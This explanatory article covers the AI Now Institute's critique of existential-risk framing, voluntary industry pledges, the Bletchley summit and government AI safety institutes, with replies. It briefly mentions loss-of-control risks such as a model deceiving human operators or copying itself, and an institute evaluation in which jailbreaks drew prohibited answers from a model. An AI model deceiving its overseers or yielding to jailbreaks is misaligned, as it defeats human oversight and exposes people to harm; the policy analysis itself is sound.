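# AI Now's critique of existential-risk framing, AI safety institutes and voluntary commitments, and the replies to it

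## AI Now, the 2023 pledges and the safety institutes

The AI Now Institute is a US non-profit that studies the social consequences of AI and proposes policies to restrain the companies that build it. Since 2023 it has argued against an approach to governing AI that took shape that year. Under this approach, governments concentrate on the extreme dangers of the most advanced systems, companies make public promises about their own conduct, and government institutes test the companies' newest models. AI Now objects that this draws attention away from harm AI already does, lets the companies shape their own rules, and makes ever-larger systems look inevitable. Researchers who study catastrophic risk answer that the extreme dangers are serious enough to need their own rules and testing, and that work on them need not displace work on other problems.

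AI Now's own finances are relevant because much of the dispute concerns the influence of money. The institute was founded in 2017. It says it has operated independently since mid-2022 and accepts no money from corporate donors, including technology firms. Foundations fund its work, and AI Now says they generally do not tie grants to particular projects and have no say over its findings. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, invited AI Now's leaders to advise it on AI.

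Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive directors, and Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, speak for the institute in this dispute. Khlaaf argues from safety engineering, the discipline that shows systems such as reactors and aircraft to be acceptably unlikely to cause death or serious damage in a stated use. Two terms recur in what the three write. Concentration of power means that a few firms control AI's data, computing capacity, talent and capital, and gain political influence as a result. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain.

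### Existential risk and present harms

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Present harms are damage from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, wrongful denial of benefits and worse working conditions. Courts and journalists can find the victims of present harms, but no existential catastrophe from AI has happened, so the argument for taking that risk seriously has to rest on reasoning, experiments and trends in what AI systems can do.

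Many AI risks fall between present harms, in AI Now's usual sense, and existential ones. For example, an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon that killed a great many people without ending humanity. Governments tend to discuss such dangers as "frontier" risks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to train.

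A small circle of philosophers and computer scientists had discussed existential risk from AI for years before it became a political subject in the spring of 2023. In March an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on research into AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, over 350 people signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern machine learning; Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft.

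The sentence was 22 words long and did not cover how AI might cause extinction, how likely that was or what anyone should do. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described it as a "coming out" for people who had voiced such fears only in private. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (separate from AI Now, but an ally on many points), called the sentence "self-serving hype". Baker argued that hypothetical dangers distract the public and regulators from concrete ones, such as exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. Hendrycks thought it reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

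### What the companies promised in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden's White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about its own conduct that no AI-specific law obliges it to keep. There were eight, under three headings, which the law firm Hogan Lovells set out in *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks*:

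- Safety before release. The companies would test their systems before releasing them, and would share information about managing AI risks with one another, with governments and with outside researchers.
- Security. They would spend money on cybersecurity, in particular to protect the unreleased weights of their models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They would also make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses.
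- Public trust. They would develop watermarks or similar techniques to identify AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and put advanced AI to wider use, in particular on large social problems.

The pledges covered present harms, but more weakly than security risks. The companies promised security tests "carried out in part by independent experts", and the White House named biosecurity and cybersecurity as the major risks the tests should guard against, as O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. The companies promised research on bias and privacy. They also promised to report flaws publicly, including effects on fairness, but they did not promise to hold back a product that discriminated.

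The pledges had no enforcement mechanism. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, observed in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had not described how it would hold the companies to their commitments. O'Brien and Miller likewise found no detail on who would audit the technology. The testing pledge set no standard for a model to meet, so a company could keep it and still decide for itself which results were bad enough to delay a release.

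Officials presented the pledges as a stopgap. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "one immediate step and an important bridge to government action". The administration was then drafting an executive order on AI, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had promised legislation. The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

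Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further in July 2023, saying the company would support a licensing regime for "highly capable models". O'Brien and Miller reported that some experts and smaller competitors were suspicious of such proposals, because the cost of complying might push small firms out and leave the field to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

### The Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, brought the subject to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The guests included Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, and Elon Musk, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). In a speech a week earlier, Sunak had said that existential risk was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that its consequences would be incredibly serious if it came about. He also said that Britain would not rush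 to regulate, and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the text published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its second and third paragraphs concern everyday uses of AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice, where the signatories affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of dealing with fairness, bias, privacy and accountability. The declaration then discusses "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models, and some narrow ones, that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The signatories said these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or failures of control, and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.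 The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

The declaration gives more weight to frontier risk than to everyday harms in its passage on what the governments would do next. Their agenda for "addressing frontier AI risk" was to build a shared scientific understanding of AI safety risks and to develop national policies based on those risks. For everyday harms, they welcomed work already under way in other forums. The declaration is not binding. In it, governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

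On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China went further than the declaration. Ten countries and the European Union met representatives of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They reached an understanding on pre-deployment testing, which examines a model for dangerous abilities or faults before its release. Sunak, as chair, issued it in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Participants agreed that testing should take place both before and after release and cover national security, public safety and significant societal harms. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen.

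The agreement is softly worded. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and they will share results "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". It sets no deadline for companies to hand over models and has no provision for a model that performs badly in testing.

The summit's guest list was also disputed. *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (UKTN, 2023) reported that Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, had said in early October to expect around 100 attendees, drawn roughly from ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 organisations besides the host: 27 governments, seven multilateral bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and 46 entries under "academia and civil society". More than half of those 46 are universities, learned academies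 or other research bodies. The list includes no trade unions. It does include AI Now, and Kak spoke at the summit. It also includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both work on harms from AI in current use.

More than 100 organisations protested in an open letter before the summit. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data coordinated it, and Amnesty International and the largest US union federation signed. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* quotes the main passages. The signatories objected to a closed event about the remote risks of "systems built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They pointed instead to dismissal by algorithm, loan decisions that depend on a person's postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

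Amnesty's David Nolan and Hajira Maryam added afterwards, in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, that a few select civil society members had received last-minute invitations and that no human rights groups were present. The official list appears to contradict the last claim, since it includes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group. Mozilla signed the protest letter while its foundation had a place at the summit. The complaint about proportions is better supported, because few of the invited bodies represent workers, claimants or others subject to automated decisions, whereas nearly every leading AI developer had a place.

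### The safety institutes and their powers

Sunak used the summit to launch the UK AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own around the same time. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, but usually cannot block their release. The British one grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had already given £100 million. The UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), tasked it with evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public.

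The case for a state body rested on two gaps. Most evaluation of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge, about weapons for instance, that only governments hold. The paper listed four areas for early evaluation:

- abilities that could help a malicious person, such as skill in cybercrime or in biology and chemistry;
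- effects on society, including biased outputs, privacy harms, manipulation and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of the safeguards on a model, and how easily an attacker could break them;
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators, copying itself without help or adapting to people's attempts to intervene.

So the institute's original remit covered both sides of AI Now's distinction, listing discrimination alongside loss of control, the route to existential catastrophe that most worries safety researchers. But the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as "safe", and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. The government also conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model can do.

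The US institute had a similar design and less money. It sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), it defined AI risks and offered guidance on reducing them. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* gives its budget as $10 million and reports that it signed research and evaluation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint evaluation of the biological, cyber and software abilities of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When testers tried jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, the model gave "answers that should have been prevented". Neither institute had the power to make Anthropic submit the model or act on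 the finding.

Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea set up institutes the following year. Digital Watch found that only one of these bodies, the European Union's AI Office, had regulatory authority. It can investigate breaches of the EU's AI Act and ask a developer to correct them. Another weakness of the US institute was that it depended on a presidential order, which the next president could withdraw.

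Both the British and the American institutes changed their names in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. The institute's founding paper only partly supports them, since it included biased outputs and discrimination in its four evaluation areas. The same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services. AI Now criticised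 the institute's new ties to the defence ministry, drawing on its argument from safety engineering.

On 3 June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. The center stayed within NIST and kept testing under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it a new task, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its list of duties omits bias and discrimination, as the British institute's now does. It also omits loss of control, which the British institute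 continued to study.

Neither change brought new legal powers. In late 2026 the UK institute, by then part of the Cabinet Office, still received models before release under voluntary agreements, so its access depended on goodwill. In September the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, as The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada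 Lovelace Institute said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

The American body has since changed its name again. The Associated Press reported on 30 November, in a story WSOC-TV ran as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), that it is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

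## AI Now's argument: diversion, industry-written rules and scale

AI Now set out its case in short texts between July 2023 and May 2024, and then at length in Brennan, Kak and Myers West's *Artificial Power* (2025), a report on the AI industry. Three claims run through them:

- Diversion. Time that politicians and the public spend on hypothetical dangers excuses the systems already in use.
- Industry-written rules. Governments treat a few companies as the experts on risk, and so end up with rules that suit those companies.
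- Scale. If both ability and danger grow with a model's size, ever-larger models look inevitable, and only firms with vast resources look fit to manage them.

The claims can be judged separately. Someone who doubts that talk of extinction distracts anybody can still object to companies writing their own rules. Each claim also combines factual statements, which evidence could disprove, with judgments about whose interests matter most.

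### Diversion

In *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, a November 2023 essay in The Atlantic, Myers West and Kak began with that May's extinction statement and Sunak's warning that humanity could lose control of AI. They wrote that such fears bring science-fiction films to mind, while AI already threatens people's livelihoods and bodies and harms the most vulnerable people most. Their examples included patients who wrongly lost health cover, people who stayed in custody because of an algorithm that supposedly predicts crime, target-selection software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, surveillance of workers, and emotion-recognition tools that guide hiring despite flawed science.

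The argument has four steps:

1. Public attention and legislative time are limited, so subjects compete for them.
2. Since 2023, dangers from future models have taken a large share of both.
3. Rules aimed at future models do not reach products already on sale.
4. Governments and companies that act on future dangers feel less pressure to act on present harms.

If all four hold, AI systems with a record of harm escape the scrutiny that the record would justify.

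The White House pledges of July 2023 are good evidence for the third step. They mostly applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" (O'Brien and Miller 2023, *Biden announces AI safeguards after meeting with tech leaders*), meaning models more powerful than GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E 2 and similar releases from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. A company could therefore keep most of its promises without changing anything it already sold.

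The second and fourth steps are also factual, but harder to establish. Concern about two subjects can grow at the same time, and a minister who worries about bioweapons may become more willing to regulate hiring software too. Surveys and experiments can test whether one concern crowds out the other, but in its texts AI Now mostly asserts that it does.

AI Now also makes a value judgment by giving priority to people whom AI is harming now, especially those with the least power to object. Someone who thinks that even a small chance of extinction outweighs every present harm could accept all four steps of the argument and still conclude that extinction risk deserved the attention. To answer that person, AI Now would have to argue either that the chance is negligible or that known harm to living people should take priority over uncertain harm to everyone.

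### Rules that suit the companies

When the White House announced the pledges, Kak objected first to how they were made. "A closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough," she told O'Brien and Miller. She said a much wider public debate would raise issues that companies "almost certainly won't voluntarily commit to", because the results would be different and might affect their business models.

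Her reasoning does not depend on bad faith. Suppose a government asks the leading developers which risks matter and what they are willing to do. Each developer can sincerely offer to test whether its models help people make biological weapons, since such tests have little effect on its products or income. It is much less likely to offer to stop collecting personal data, pay for the writing its models learned from, or give up a partnership with a cloud provider. The government ends up with a list of what the companies were willing to promise, which may differ a good deal from a list of the gravest harms.

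The pledges' omissions support Kak's account only weakly. O'Brien and Miller noted that the pledges did not deal with jobs, market competition, the resources needed to build the models, or copyright. Rules on any of these would have raised the companies' costs or weakened their position, so leaving them out fits the account. But the White House wanted quick promises on safety while Congress worked on legislation, and it may have left the other subjects for later.

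AI Now, EPIC and Accountable Tech, another US advocacy group, made a harsher charge in August 2023. In their joint policy framework, *Zero Trust AI Governance*, they wrote that industry leaders warn of extinction and call for regulation in public while "privately lobbying against meaningful accountability measures". This is an allegation about conduct, so lobbying records can help confirm or refute it. According to the framework, the companies favour regulation with lengthy processes that put off action, complicated regimes that agencies struggle to enforce, and rules that leave injured people to prove their case.

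The Senate gave AI Now another example. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023, as well as off-the-record briefings for senators. On 15 May 2024 the four senators published 31 pages of recommendations to Congress. One was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence (Mintz, *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda*, 2024).

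Kak and Myers West responded that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They wrote that evidence and ideas for regulation already existed, but the momentum to use them had gone into a closed, industry-dominated process. They called the proposals "no substitute for enforceable law" and said time to pass such law was running out. They also feared that the $32 billion, which the senators presented as a way to democratise AI, would flow back to the firms that own the computing infrastructure.

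Five days after the roadmap, EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates published a rival, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), to which AI Now contributed. It makes the most general version of the claim about industry-written rules, which is that a legislative process that starts "with industry in the driver's seat" will fail the public and worsen AI's existing harms (quoted in Axios, 2024).

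"Functioned" describes the effect of the forums and leaves the senators' motives open. Even so, the claim requires that Congress would have acted sooner without them, and there is reason to doubt that. In the August 2023 framework, AI Now and its partners were still urging Congress to "finally" pass a strong federal privacy law, so Congress had evidently been putting off technology legislation without the forums. AI Now's complaint about who took part and whether the public could watch is stronger, because it holds whatever Congress would otherwise have done.

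The Senate episode also shows that AI Now's argument about industry-written rules depends little on talk of extinction. The roadmap begins with support for American innovation. AI Now would have made the same objection to a closed process about taxes or copyright.

### Kak's remarks at Bletchley

Kak made her best-known statement of the case to government leaders and the heads of AI companies on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. She was one of three civil society representatives at the table, according to a press report that the AI Now Institute reposted. AI Now published what she said as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023).

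She began by welcoming the testing agreement that Sunak had just announced, saying it was "great to see global momentum towards independent testing of AI systems before release". But she said the consensus among the companies was voluntary and therefore fragile, and would remain so until lawmakers who answered to the public wrote it into national law. She asked why a developer would change a product in a way that cut its profits if nothing obliged it to.

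Kak then asked whether testers had the incentives and resources to be independent, and the access, transparency and legal protection that their work requires. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. A researcher who probes a product without its maker's consent may lose access to it or face a lawsuit. Her questions applied directly to the British institute Sunak was launching, which depended from its founding on access that companies granted voluntarily.

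Kak's third point was that there should be "real enforceable consequences" when evaluations reveal harms, and that companies must not release a system widely until they have shown that they have dealt with its risks. The Bletchley agreement provided for no such consequences. Her condition would also have reversed the usual default, under which a company may release a product unless someone can show that it breaks the law. Developers would have to demonstrate compliance with existing law too, so the requirement would cover discrimination and privacy as well as weapons.

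She then made the diversion argument. "As we look to the frontier, we cannot give the present a clean chit," she said, using an Indian English phrase for a certificate of innocence. She asked what would happen to systems already on the market with known effects on work, privacy and information.

Kak also asked "safety for whom?" She argued that laboratory tests could not answer this because a system's safety depends on where people use it and on whom. She recalled that Kamala Harris had said the day before that the risks are "existential" for an elderly person who loses health cover or someone wrongly imprisoned because of facial recognition. Harris and Kak were using the word for catastrophes in individual lives, while the extinction statement concerns the end of humanity. These harms call for different evidence and different precautions. The remark is a judgment about whose losses deserve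 to be called existential. It is not evidence about how likely extinction is, and Kak gave no estimate of that in the speech.

A safety researcher could agree with most of this. Kak did not call the extreme dangers imaginary. She accepted that testing before release was worthwhile and wanted it to be compulsory, independent and backed by the power to stop a release.

She was blunter about the summit. "There has been a complete industry capture of this conversation," she told a journalist, in a comment that the AI Now Institute also reposted. She added that if industry set the tone, it would not be enough to say "we want regulation", because the resulting regulation would further entrench the industry's interests. "Complete" is hard to square with a summit at which she had a seat and whose declaration mentions fairness, bias and privacy. Her prediction about future rules is more useful, since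 it can be checked against later laws and lobbying.

### Scale

After those reactions, Kak said her "one simple point" was that governments risked entrenching the dominance of a handful of private companies. She said those companies had gained their position through a business model built on surveillance, and that regulators had let it happen by acting late.

She then connected this history to the summit, where she heard "a linearity and inevitability" in the way people talked about AI. She said they assumed that larger scale meant more capability. People who accept this tend to overlook that each increase in scale raises demand for resources that few firms control. Her examples were AI chips, on which Nvidia has a near monopoly, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the private datasets that large technology companies own.

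In AI Now's account, developers and governments assume that models become more able as they grow. People who worry about extreme risks add that more able models are more dangerous. On both views, the largest models matter most. Only a few companies can build them, so only those companies appear to understand them. A government that starts from these assumptions will discuss how the companies should manage the race to build bigger models, but is unlikely to ask whether there should be a race or whether smaller, specialized systems would serve the public better.

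Kak said that concentration of power was bad for innovation and national security and was deepening global inequality. Financial regulators in the United States and Britain had warned of "single points of failure", which arise when so many institutions depend on one supplier that a single fault can spread through the system. She thought the most important harm was to democracy, when a few private actors have so much influence over economic and political institutions. This objection is mainly a judgment of value, unlike the regulators' empirical claim about how systems fail, and it would stand even if the dominant firms made excellent and harmless products.

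In the AI Now Institute's *Executive Summary* to *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West date the "bigger-is-better" approach to around 2012, when it became clear that existing algorithms improved substantially with more data and computing power. The large technology companies already had both, and quickly hired the researchers who could use them. Their laboratories then came to dominate the leading machine-learning conferences. AI Now concludes that the field's direction "lines up neatly" with the interests of the firms that hold the resources.

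AI Now's argument about scale explains why the largest companies like building very large models. It does not show that they chose this approach over another that would have worked as well, and AI Now's account of 2012 suggests that the results persuaded many researchers. If larger models are more capable, the dangers that come with capability may be real no matter who profits. The argument is strongest against the claim that very large models are "inevitable", because building them takes money, electricity, land and permits, and governments influence the supply of all of these.

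### General intelligence as the argument that ends argument

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* develops the argument about scale by challenging the idea of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means an AI system that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of intellectual work, though there is no agreed definition. The report's opening chapter, *The AGI Mythology* by Brennan, Kak and Myers West, traces the term to 1997, when researchers used it to distinguish a broad intelligence from "expert systems", programs that follow fixed rules in a narrow field. OpenAI and other companies revived it in the 2010s, and it later became central to their marketing. The chapter cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI by a profit figure of $100 billion.

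AI Now writes that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal "so abstract and absolute" that it takes priority over every other. Such a goal seems to justify any harm done in pursuing it. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres on the ground that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. By his reasoning, society should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of finding a solution.

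AI Now argues that people who promise AGI, unlike earlier promoters of technology, do not have to show how it would solve the problem in question. It says critics cannot point to the faults of current models, because AGI will by definition be something new without those faults. AGI also has no agreed definition or date, so no failure along the way can count against the promise. AI Now concludes that it is better to ask whom the focus on AGI serves.

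AI Now argues that the belief that AGI is always close keeps investors' money flowing into the chips and data centres that the largest firms need. Politicians benefit too, because the belief that another company will reach AGI if one fails gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. Technical experts, meanwhile, gain authority over fields they do not know well. Nurses, parents and workers had fought for a say in whether hospitals, schools and employers should adopt AI, but in stories about AGI transforming the economy they appear as passive recipients of change.

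AI Now then extends the criticism to those who warn about AGI. Arguments about existential risk "often have the same effect" as the boosters' promises, it writes, because they too describe AI systems as all-powerful when the systems are flawed. They support the idea that the United States must keep dangerous tools out of China's hands, and so encourage export controls and an arms race. They also draw attention to the products they warn against, and reduce a broad subject to a dispute over whether to speed up or slow down. According to AI Now, the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry's development.

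AI Now offers little evidence for that last group of claims. It gives no figures on whether warnings of extinction increased adoption or investment, and competition with China has causes unrelated to extinction. Promises and warnings also differ in their implications for policy, since people who promise AGI want governments to remove obstacles, while many who warn about it want governments to create some.

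There is more evidence for AI Now's doubts about AGI itself, though it is now dated. The chapter cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. But a model that falls well short of AGI can still help someone attack a hospital's computers. AI Now also dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a test of a narrow ability to answer closed questions. In September 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, declared its hardest tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The complaint that such tests are narrow is still reasonable, but AI Now's reference to "the shallowness of today's AI models" is harder to defend than it was in 2025.

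The chapter's historical comparison also has problems. AI Now likens today's spending to the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme on which the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s. The programme was meant to advance AI in general by expanding computing power and data, and it failed to meet its own goals. But AI Now also says that the same approach succeeded after 2012, so the earlier failure is weak evidence that it will stall now.

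AI Now describes AI as both feeble and a grave threat. These claims are largely compatible, because the harms it has in mind don't require capable models. A benefits system that makes mistakes harms claimants because it works badly, and a company can use a mediocre tool to justify dismissals or win a government contract. AI Now's case about present harms therefore holds whether the models are weak or strong, but its criticism of those who fear catastrophe depends more on the models being weak.

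### How the tone hardened

At Bletchley, Kak seemed to expect governments to act. She pointed to "momentum" outside the summit. President Biden's executive order had encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider new rules on competition in AI, and the British competition authority had reported on the market for language models. By June 2025 AI Now was calling the US government, under both Biden and Trump, the industry's "chief enabler".

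AI Now also became more critical of the 2023 pledges. In July 2023 Kak had said that they were not enough. In the final chapter of *Artificial Power*, AI Now calls the progress the companies reported after a year "milquetoast". It says they reported testing their models internally but could not show that the testing reduced any risk, and that by concentrating on subjects such as bioweapons they ignored the exploitation of consumers and workers. It adds that in April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limits, saying the model was not "at the frontier". This is one of AI Now's better examples of diversion, because OpenAI used the frontier category as a reason to disclose less about a product on sale.

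AI Now is also more hostile in its 2025 texts to people who worry about extinction, whom Kak had not criticised in her Bletchley speech. It writes of "fearmongering" and of a "misplaced focus" on the moral puzzles of hypothetical worlds. It also now counts among the public's distractions both existential risk and "technically framed bias", the treatment of discrimination as a statistical fault in a model, because both seem remote from what most people worry about. AI Now would rather campaign on prices, wages and data centres.

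Part of the contrast comes from the occasion, because AI Now was a guest at a diplomatic meeting in 2023 and was writing for allies in 2025. Its August 2023 framework already described a "toxic arms race" among "unaccountable" companies, and Kak's remark about complete capture dates from the summit itself. But AI Now's aims also changed. In 2023 it mostly asked governments to regulate the industry. In 2025 it wrote that nobody can fight "tech oligarchy" without rejecting the industry's pursuit of large-scale AI, and it gave one section the heading "It Is Time to Build—Just Not AI". In between, Trump had returned to office and put Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency to work cutting federal agencies, which AI Now regards as a case of technology companies taking over public institutions.

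Khlaaf's response to the renaming of the British safety institute falls between the two in tone. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) she welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the risks of using AI models in defence. But she warned against superficial scrutiny that would give such systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and said that evaluators must be insulated from partnerships with industry. Kak had used the same phrase in 2023, but about products that nobody was going to examine at all.

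### What AI Now asks for instead

AI Now's core proposals have not changed since August 2023, when the institute and two partners proposed that governments begin by vigorously enforcing existing laws, adopt "bright-line" rules that are simple to administer, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, quoted the last proposal with approval in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024).

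*Artificial Power* fills in the details. The AI Now Institute proposes, among other things:

- bans on particular uses, including emotion detection, "social scoring" of individuals, the use of surveillance data to set prices or wages, and the use of AI to deny health insurance claims;
- duties on everyone from the developer of a general-purpose model to the business that uses it, such as publishing details of training data and testing each application before release;
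- a right for people to override an AI system's decisions, and councils of those affected with a say in whether an organisation uses the system at all;
- independent testing, and enforcement agencies with enough staff to investigate AI themselves;
- measures against market power, such as forcing companies to delete models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and banning the largest cloud companies from investing in competing AI firms.

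Some of these powers already exist. The Federal Trade Commission developed the deletion remedy during the first Trump administration and has used it in several cases.

AI Now prefers bans to audits and risk assessments because those procedures have tended to strengthen the leading companies and work only where regulators have the capacity to check them. A ban on emotion detection, for example, requires no judgment about how well a particular detector works. Whether a ban is easier to enforce than those procedures probably depends on the ban. An inspector can see whether a school has replaced its teachers with AI, but it is much harder to prove that a retailer used surveillance data to set one customer's price.

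Who should carry the burden of proof is mainly a question of values, because someone has to lose out while nobody knows whether a system is harmful. If regulators must prove harm first, the public is exposed to any harm while the evidence accumulates. Requiring companies to prove safety first causes delays, which also hurt people who would have benefited from a useful product. AI Now puts the burden on companies, which have the money and the information.

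AI Now's programme partly overlaps with that of researchers who fear catastrophe, many of whom also want binding duties on the developers of the largest models. AI Now opposes the position of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has urged lawmakers to regulate the use of AI and leave its development alone. With more than 50 other experts, AI Now urged the European Commission not to exempt general-purpose models from the EU's AI Act, partly because their developers tend to be the largest and best-resourced firms in the market.

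The main difficulty with a burden of proof is that someone competent has to judge the proof. AI Now reports that as of January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were the only US agencies known to have the staff to detect and investigate unlawful uses of AI, and that both teams had since shrunk considerably. It wants governments to rebuild that capacity, but the industry would also gain more by capturing a stronger regulator. Companies might also satisfy a vague demand for proof with weak tests of their own choosing. AI Now proposes a stricter standard for power grids, nuclear plants and military systems, where nobody could use a general-purpose model until it had passed the traditional tests of safety engineering.

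## AI Now's argument from safety engineering

AI Now proposes that general-purpose models should pass traditional safety tests before anyone connects them to a power grid or a weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) give the fullest version of the technical argument behind this proposal in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that companies and government testers have adopted the terms of safety engineering without its methods, and that the danger is greatest in military AI, where a failure can kill people.

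By this argument, even a company that tested its models honestly and published everything it found could not call them safe, because nobody had settled what the models were for or how often they could be allowed to fail.

### Where risk thresholds came from

The argument starts with Chauncey Starr, a founder of risk analysis who worked as an engineer on the Manhattan Project and later for Atomics International, which tried to commercialize nuclear power. Starr thought engineers could estimate how likely an accident is, how many people it would hurt and what would make it rarer, but that how much of that risk people should accept was a matter of public values. He thought the engineer's job in a democracy ended before that decision, and he regarded a society that let technical experts make it as leaning towards autocracy.

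Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society or a person will accept. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which nobody may use a system or its operators must add safeguards. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, or 100 per million, which he took to be roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. He wanted designers to aim far lower.

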